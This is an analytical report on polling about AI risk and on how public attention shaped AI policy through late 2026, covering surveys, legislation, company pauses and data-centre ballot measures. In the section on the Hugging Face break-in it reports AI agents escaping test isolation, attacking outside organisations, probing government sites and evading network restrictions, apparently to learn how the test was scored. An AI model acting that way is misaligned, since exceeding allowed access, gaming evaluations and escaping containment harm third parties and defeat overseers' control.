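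Prompting affects survey results at least as much as wording does. A British survey asked people to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list. About 9% mentioned AI, far fewer than mentioned climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) or pandemics (37%). But when YouGov asked Britons directly about AI as a threat to humanity, three-quarters said they were concerned. Both results can be right, because most people worry about AI when someone raises it but few would raise it themselves.

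A week of alarming headlines may do little to close that gap. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety, and newspapers were full of warnings about the future of the human race. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that week that only 18% of Britons first thought of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% first thought of everyday matters such as jobs. These figures were almost the same as in an earlier survey.

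The news in September 2026 was more dramatic, and 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. The three-point rise is within the margin of error, so it may be chance. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its September survey to the same warnings.

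Some people also doubted the motives behind the warnings. About half of respondents to the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity sincerely believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful. Warnings from executives may therefore make some people more cynical as well as worrying others.

### Whether learning more makes people more worried

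A longer conversation can have a larger effect than headlines. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, presented counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. The event lasted about an hour. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after, including a question on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

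The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had heard only a little about the subject were the most likely to raise theirs.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Kestin and Soares conclude that such events can change how newcomers see the risk. That seems right for the hour after the talk, but nobody surveyed the attendees again a month later. They had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and their estimates were already ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that knowledge protects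 people from persuasion.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested American adults on what current AI systems can do. It found that those who knew more recognised the risks more readily and were more likely to support strong regulation, though people with low scores also had concerns. One pollster concluded the opposite about nanotechnology, finding that people who had heard a lot about it were much more likely to expect benefits. But worried people may read more about AI, just as enthusiasts probably read more about nanotechnology, so neither result shows that teaching the public about a technology will make people more or less afraid of it.

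### Britain, China and other countries

Britons seem about as uneasy as Americans. In spring 2026, King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* reported that 41% of the public were afraid of AI, and that 24% thought it was positive for humanity while 39% disagreed. The gap between that 41% and the 75% who told YouGov they were concerned is another sign that people readily describe themselves as "concerned".

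Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned. That share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. The survey did not include China.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The difference is too large to be random sampling error, but the Chinese figure probably overstates how positive the public is about AI. Ipsos interviews people online, and its respondents in China tend to be more urban, educated and prosperous than the rest of the population. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

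The question was also about products, and people can like a product while fearing what the technology may become. Americans make a similar distinction. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. To find out whether Chinese citizens fear a catastrophe, a pollster would have to ask them about one, using a question also asked in other countries. Good public data of that kind do not seem to exist, so the common claim that only Western publics worry about extinction from AI is unproven.

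### Concern levelled off while salience rose

By 2026 American concern about AI was high but no longer growing much on the general questions that pollsters had repeated. A March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, described by Birnbaum (2026) in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%, despite serious accidents with AI systems and public warnings from AI companies' leaders in the intervening six months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* also describes views of AI as steady between spring and summer.

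Salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others, seems to have followed a different course. In December 2025 Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project, asked 1,000 registered voters to choose the five issues "most important for the President and Congress to focus on". AI was close to the bottom of the list of 22 issues, chosen by 7% of voters, while 57% chose inflation (*2025 Wrapped*, 2025). The share choosing AI reportedly reached 21% in 2026.

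| What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the United States over ten years (Annenberg) | 39%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| AI is one of the five most important issues (Navigator) | 7%, December 2025 | 21%, reported in 2026 |

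Chance could easily produce the two-point change in Quinnipiac's figure. It is unlikely to explain Navigator's 14-point rise between two samples of about 1,000, provided Navigator kept the same question and a similar list of issues. The tripling is less impressive than it sounds, because voters could choose five issues. In December they chose between four and five on average, so about 21% named a typical issue on the list. If the later figure is right, AI rose from well below that level to about average.

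Other polls show a similar trend. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for a climate coalition, ranked 40 issues by asking people which was the most important facing the country. In March AI ranked thirtieth, but it was gaining importance faster than any other issue the firm tracked. By October it ranked eleventh of sixteen issues on Pew's list. The lists differ too much to compare the ranks directly, but AI was clearly no longer near the bottom.

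Salience can rise while concern stays flat because the questions measure different things. Someone who already expected AI to do harm in 2025 does not add to the number of pessimists in 2026, but may decide that the government should act. Political campaigns can encourage this without making more people worried. By early 2026, AI investors were spending tens of millions of dollars to elect sympathetic candidates, and residents of towns across the country were arguing about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems.

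The available polls can't rule out that concern about catastrophe rose over the summer without showing up in Quinnipiac's trend. The question Quinnipiac repeated is about daily life, and a person who came to fear extinction might still find AI useful at work. Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier figure for its question on human survival.

Democratic and Republican voters differ somewhat on how dangerous AI is, and more on how much it matters to their vote. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) notes that the same share of each group, 17%, thought this almost certain. Pew Research Center found that AI was very important to the vote of 54% of those who supported Democratic candidates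 for Congress, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans. Republican voters may share much of the worry but have other priorities, or they may be reluctant to stress an issue on which Trump has dismissed the warnings.

### What the exit poll measured

In the exit poll for the November 2026 congressional elections, 23% of voters said that AI and data centres were crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor. The combined 56% is not comparable with the 7% in Navigator's poll a year earlier, because Navigator's voters had to choose among 22 issues, while voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor.

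The larger problem is that the question covered two subjects. A voter might give the same yes because she fears that AI will escape human control, because her electricity bill has gone up, or because a company wants to build near her house. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the result as a finding about data centres, and many voters may well have understood the question that way.

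People's objections to data centres are mostly local and practical. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed having one in their community, and their main reasons were electricity costs, water use and noise. Stopping a data centre would not make AI safer if the company built it in the next county. Opinion also changes with factors unrelated to the technology. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a survey in which half of adults supported a plan to build more of them in the United States, but fewer did so when the question mentioned Trump.

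Annenberg's two surveys give the clearest evidence that people's views on data centres are separate from their views on AI. Both had just over 1,300 respondents, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). In four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed at 39%. If pollsters had asked about both in one question, they would probably have recorded a change in views on AI when only views on data centres had changed. Many people were also just learning that data centres existed. In December 2025, only 43% of Americans had heard even a little about them, according to Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (2026).

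The subjects are related, however. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Some voters may oppose a data centre as a way of opposing the AI industry, because it is the only part of the industry they can do anything about. But the link could also run the other way, if anger about a noisy data centre leads people to dislike AI.

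Pew avoided the difficulty by asking separately how important AI was to people's vote and what they thought of politicians who supported building data centres nearby. Before the election, 61% of registered voters said they disliked such politicians, while 8% liked them. Even the question about AI's importance does not isolate fear of catastrophe, since a voter worried about his job would also call AI very important. The exit poll shows that the danger of a catastrophe was a major factor or more for at most 56% of voters. The true share could be far lower, and measuring it would have required a question that named the danger.

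## What public attention has changed in AI policy

By late 2026 most Americans said they were worried about AI, and more of them wanted politicians to deal with it. Voters did not drive all of the important decisions that governments and companies had made about AI by then. People inside the industry prompted some, and accidents prompted others. When voters decided something directly, it was usually whether to allow a data centre.

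### The early warnings and the founding of OpenAI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers signed it. The letter didn't propose a law or a pause. Its clearest result was a $10 million donation from Musk to the institute, most of which went to researchers as grants.

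Critics say that such warnings drew founders and investors into a race to build the technology. OpenAI is a good test because its founders left a written record. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's book. In a May email to Musk, later made public by a lawsuit, he wrote that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Seven years later it released ChatGPT, and its rivals hurried to catch up.

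Bostrom's term "attention hazard" fits this quite well, though OpenAI's founders, unlike al-Qaeda's leaders, said they wanted to prevent harm. Altman made the critics' point himself in 2023, when he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI since the early 2000s, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the field, helping the laboratory DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a critic, but his own emails support the claim about OpenAI.

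One reply is that the race to build powerful AI had already started. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, while trying to improve machine translation. This is persuasive evidence that companies would have built powerful AI anyway, but weaker evidence about when. OpenAI probably made it happen sooner, though nobody can measure by how much.

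Another reply is that the warnings also created the field of AI safety. Musk's gift paid for some of its first academic projects, and OpenAI hired safety researchers early on. But some of OpenAI's staff left over safety concerns and founded Anthropic in 2021, which added another competitor.

A few wealthy technologists founded OpenAI in response to warnings about AI, at a time when most voters had heard little about the subject. A private memo to Musk and Altman might have had the same effect. OpenAI's founding is therefore better evidence against alarming a small elite than against public debate.

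### The two statements of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published another letter. The institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading company paused. Musk signed the letter the same month he set up an AI company, xAI.

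The second statement, in May, was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. It included no call for specific action, which probably made it easier for the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met all three six days earlier. On 7 June he announced that Britain would hold an international summit on AI safety.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British and American governments also set up institutes to test advanced models, though companies gave the institutes access voluntarily.

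Insiders seem to have driven this more than voters did. Even in the week of the summit, few Britons thought first of human survival when AI came up. Two days before the summit, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. His aide Bruce Reed told a reporter that Biden had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. President Donald Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day in office in January 2025.

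The European Union's rules have lasted longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and after ChatGPT's release legislators added duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 those companies have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks. ChatGPT's release evidently changed the law, but politicians had used the chatbot too, so they may not have needed pressure from voters.

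### A veto in California and a vote in the Senate

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case in which public support was not enough to make a bill law. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and outside audits, and it would have let the state sue them over a disaster. The legislature passed it in August 2024. Most polls showed a majority in favour, but supporters of the bill had paid for many of them, and a business group's poll with different wording found the opposite.

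Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had several members of Congress from his own party. Few Californians were likely to vote against a governor over AI at the time, so he risked little by vetoing it.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require outside audits. The debate over SB 1047 may have made this law possible by showing legislators which parts the companies would fight.

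In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. State attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians had all campaigned against it. Most of them were concerned about children, consumers or copied voices rather than catastrophe, but their victory also protected state laws on catastrophic risk. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had promoted the provision, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear.

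The Trump administration then tried to achieve much the same thing without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In February 2026 the White House told legislators in Utah that a Republican bill on AI safety was "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, then won 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator.

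### The break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the outside world and from one another, but between 11 and 13 July agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

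Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some training after finding that its models had breached three organisations during tests. The companies were responding to incidents that their own staff had investigated, and there is little sign that voters influenced them. Publicity may still have made it harder for them to continue as before.

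In another case, OpenAI's agents probed US government websites over the summer, including a Medicare portal, but OpenAI did not disclose this until late September. Until then, neither patients nor most politicians could debate the matter, however much they cared about AI. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to the probing of government websites, while OpenAI pointed in its report to an agent that had got round network restrictions during a training run on 20 September.

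### Bills and a voluntary accord in September

The Hugging Face attack alarmed members of Congress, and so did the insiders who spoke out afterwards. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin, the host of a podcast that favours strong regulation, thinks the attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The timing is consistent with that view. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described several new efforts in Congress in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out.

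Attention often revived existing bills, whose sponsors had a text ready when a crisis came. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in 2025 on testing advanced AI. They now demanded a vote on it, and told Senate leaders that the recent attacks had removed any doubt about what agents could do. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, a month before the break-in.

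None of these bills passed before the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Senator John Kennedy would seek unanimous approval for a bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch", because he thought anything larger "would be impossible". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards. But the Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that the companies "can self-police", and Trump called the danger a hoax (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). The lack of a federal law in September 2026, when public alarm was high, suggests that alarm alone is not enough to produce one.

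On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but the accord is voluntary. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson promised "steady hands" that day but no legislation. The accord may have been as much a substitute for a law as a step towards one, since politicians could now say they had done something.

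States went further, and some began to require outside audits, a requirement in SB 1047 that California's later law had left out. New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. State legislators wrote these laws with help from specialists, and most voters had probably never heard of the laws. But in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who campaigns for mandatory audits, says that state laws and greater public engagement have made her more hopeful about federal rules than she was a year earlier.

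### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured restrictions in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other counts differ slightly.

Here the public clearly drove the decision. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not elected officials, first proposed more than half of the ballot measures. A campaign group told Capital B that the technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners on these measures by about 100 to 1. In the wider election, Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

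The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the result. These were local votes, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and many are much weaker than a ban. Some apply only to centres that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, and others pause approvals for 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have permission. Voters in one Kansas community passed a stricter measure, a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

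The campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, land, pollution and local control. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), a Fox Business article, reported much the same concerns as Capital B, which has a very different political position. A 25-megawatt limit may protect a town's electricity supply, but it doesn't affect how a company tests a model before releasing it.

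### How candidates with AI money fared

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wanted light national rules, and its donors included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter oversight and had support from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

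| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

On these figures the opponents of strict rules did better, winning 85% of their races, compared with 59% for the other side. But Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

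White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side funded by AI or cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. This count combines the two industries, and the biggest loss, in Ohio, involved more than $64 million of cryptocurrency money. The count also includes candidates whom Public First had supported, so it doesn't measure how voters treated opponents of regulation.

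The best example is South Carolina, where a group close to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who helped write the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores's defeat therefore doesn't necessarily mean that voters rejected AI regulation.

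That victory may have hurt the industry more than it helped. NDTV Profit reports that many of OpenAI's employees objected after the race, and that Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. Insiders therefore weakened the campaign against regulation several months before the public voted in November. Meanwhile, Wiener won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law.

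### How far AI explains the result

Democrats took both chambers of Congress, and many people quickly called the result a verdict on AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who had campaigned on discontent about data centres. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

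Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were rated as AI "boosters". The article doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If most of them were also boosters, the 13 losses show only that Republicans did badly. A useful comparison would be whether Republican boosters lost more votes than Republican sceptics in similar districts.

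Other issues mattered more to voters. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that opposes heavy regulation of AI, cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote. An issue that so few people rank first is unlikely to explain large national swings, though it can still decide a close race. Keith Durkin, a professor in Ohio, told FOX 2 Detroit in *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that it was hard to say data centres directly caused the candidates' defeats, because voters connected data centres to the cost of living.

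Politicians may act on the story of an "AI election" even if it is exaggerated. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on AI more than the industry's money. He works for a progressive group and has an interest in saying so, but the industry also seems to have worried about voters. Sledge reports that observers attributed the industry's retreat from contested races to AI's unpopularity.

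### Congress in December 2026

The new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation on AI systems and data centres. The table shows some of the main proposals already in Congress, mostly taken from *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

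| Proposal | Subject | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic risk | Require developers to be able to shut systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Catastrophic risk | Forbid the release of superintelligent AI, and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists |
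| No Harm Data Centers Act | Data centres | Make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Data centres and energy | Change federal permits and protect other customers from data centres' energy costs |

The last of these has made the most progress. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it. The vote was only procedural, but the majority was large enough to override a veto. The safety bills have not come close to that level of support. Senators agree more easily that families shouldn't pay for a company's electricity than on who should be able to shut down an AI model, and in early December AP found no clear consensus on which of the safety bills' ideas could become law.

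The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which made it unpopular with some AI safety campaigners. Trahan is rewriting the bill to let stricter state laws stand, and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues cite a report of a more ordinary obstacle: some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

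Trump can veto any AI bill that Congress passes. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls his promise to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, but she thinks he might have to reconsider on AI legislation because it has some support in both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, also thinks Trump might be persuaded, since "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

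If Trump does not change his mind, supporters of a bill will struggle to find enough votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. To override a veto when every member votes, supporters need 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could win so many votes without another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack. A second analysis by the Cato Institute also predicts that only narrow bills will survive, though its author welcomes this.

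Congress can do some things without Trump's support. Committees can question company executives under oath, which might reveal incidents like the one at the Medicare portal sooner. Members can also attach measures to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. In late 2026 leaders of both parties supported adding limits on the sale of AI chips to China. The push gained momentum from a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Newspaper reporting and a security scare contributed far more to that measure than public debate about AI did.

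### Whether any rule has lowered the danger

Public pressure has demonstrably changed where companies can build data centres. It also helped to defeat the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. Its effect on the rules for catastrophic risk is harder to establish. Insiders started the process that led to Bletchley, specialists wrote the state laws, and an accident led to the pauses of 2026. Public concern probably made it easier for politicians to listen to the insiders, but it did not determine what the politicians did.

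Limits on data centres could lower the danger indirectly if they slowed AI development by leaving companies with less computing power. So far there is no evidence that they have done so. Companies can build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. According to the National Law Review, the new limits are likely to make existing centres more valuable, which would benefit their owners. A national moratorium would be more likely to slow development, but building could still move abroad, perhaps to places with weaker oversight.

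The rules on catastrophic risk address the right problem, but most are new and mild. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law mainly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents, so the break-in doesn't prove it useless. Reports could prevent later accidents if regulators and other companies learn from them, but it is too early to know whether they have.

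The companies' pauses are more likely to have reduced the danger, since a model cannot escape during training while training is stopped. But the benefit may end when training resumes. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, and 23 days later one of its agents got round the network restrictions. OpenAI noticed and stopped the run concerned, so its monitoring may have improved even though its containment had failed again. No law required the earlier pause or the one in September, and OpenAI said it would decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

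## Does attention prevent disasters? The general arguments

Some arguments about public debate apply to any technology. If governments usually follow public opinion, they should also follow it on engineered viruses and AI. If people usually react in time to dangers they can see, publicity should help against any danger. Political scientists and historians have tested such claims on far more cases than exist in biotechnology and AI, though most involved ordinary matters such as pensions and foreign aid.

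### Whether governments follow public opinion

One way to find out whether opinion affects policy is to compare changes in the two. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, gives the example of checking whether spending on space exploration falls over a period when public support for that spending falls. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, made such comparisons for the United States from 1935 to 1979. They found that policy tended to move in the same direction as opinion, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They also concluded that opinion often caused the change in policy, and affected policy more than policy affected opinion. But they warned against assuming that American government was responsive on every issue.

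Large changes in opinion are unusual. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) covers 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice. Opinion moved by less than six percentage points on 58% of them. Of the 556 changes too big to be chance, nearly half were smaller than ten points, and only 13% reached 20 points or more.

By that standard, American feelings about AI have changed a lot. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points in eight months after ChatGPT's release, and was just as high in 2026. However, Page and Shapiro studied what people wanted the government to do, while Pew asked how people felt, which doesn't give politicians a specific policy to follow.

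Page and Shapiro also looked at why public opinion changes. Events and television news both mattered, and the largest changes tended to follow statements by commentators and supposedly neutral experts. For example, if "arms control experts" and newspaper editorials said a proposed missile treaty would favour the Soviet Union, the public tended to turn against the treaty. Public pressure may therefore be partly an indirect way for experts to influence politicians, and it will push politicians in the wrong direction when the experts on television are wrong.

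Officials can mislead the public too. Page and Shapiro thought this happened most in foreign affairs, where the government controls much of the information, and cited the Vietnam War as one example. They found fewer blatant deceptions in domestic policy. AI may be closer to foreign affairs in this respect, because a company knows much more than anyone else about how its unreleased models behave.

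Studies of this kind probably overstate the influence of public opinion on policy, because pollsters mostly ask about issues that people are already arguing over. Burstein avoided this problem by choosing policy proposals at random. One reviewer thought the work strengthened the case that opinion influences policy on some issues but not all, and then only partly. For years, research on dangerous pathogens was the sort of subject that a sample based on polls would miss.

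### When average citizens and the affluent disagree

A government could appear to follow the public while really following its richer members, since rich and poor often want the same things. In a 2014 article, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to separate the influence of different groups. They checked whether the policy changes proposed in 1,779 American survey questions from 1981 to 2002 happened within four years. They then estimated how much the outcome depended on the wishes of people with middle incomes, people richer than 90% of the population, and interest groups. In the table, a higher number means that policy followed the group's wishes more closely.

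| Group | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens appeared to have a lot of influence, but almost none once the researchers took the other two groups into account. If this is right, a public debate that persuades typical voters but not wealthy ones will change little.

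Bashir (2015) argued that the method could not support so strong a conclusion. The opinions of average and affluent citizens were closely correlated (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement, even after Gilens and Page had corrected for survey errors), which made it hard to separate the influence of one group from that of the other. To show how badly the method could go wrong, Bashir generated artificial data in which he set each group's true influence. When he gave average citizens an influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the estimate was still practically zero in over 20% of trials.

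He also counted the 185 questions on which the two income groups took opposite sides, and average citizens got what they wanted on 47% of them. Average citizens won 30% of the time when interest groups sided with the affluent, and the affluent won 32% of the time when average citizens and interest groups both opposed them.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because average citizens were more likely than the affluent to want things left as they were, and American policy is slow to change. Even when at least 80% of people with middle incomes favoured a new policy, they got it only 47% of the time. People who want no change will therefore often get their way without having influenced anyone. Bashir's simulation is the better objection, but it shows only that average citizens could have much more influence than Gilens and Page reported.

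The preference for the status quo can help or hinder campaigns to prevent catastrophe. It makes new safety laws harder to pass, but it also helped opponents of the 2025 proposal that would have blocked state AI laws, because they only had to prevent a change.

The dispute also matters for AI because income groups differ in how they view it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in which poorer respondents were substantially more worried about AI's effects than respondents in general. It also cites research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when an issue has low salience. This fits Page and Shapiro's findings and suggests that when the public is indifferent, people who are already interested make the decisions. In AI policy, these have usually included the companies.

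### Warnings that defeat themselves

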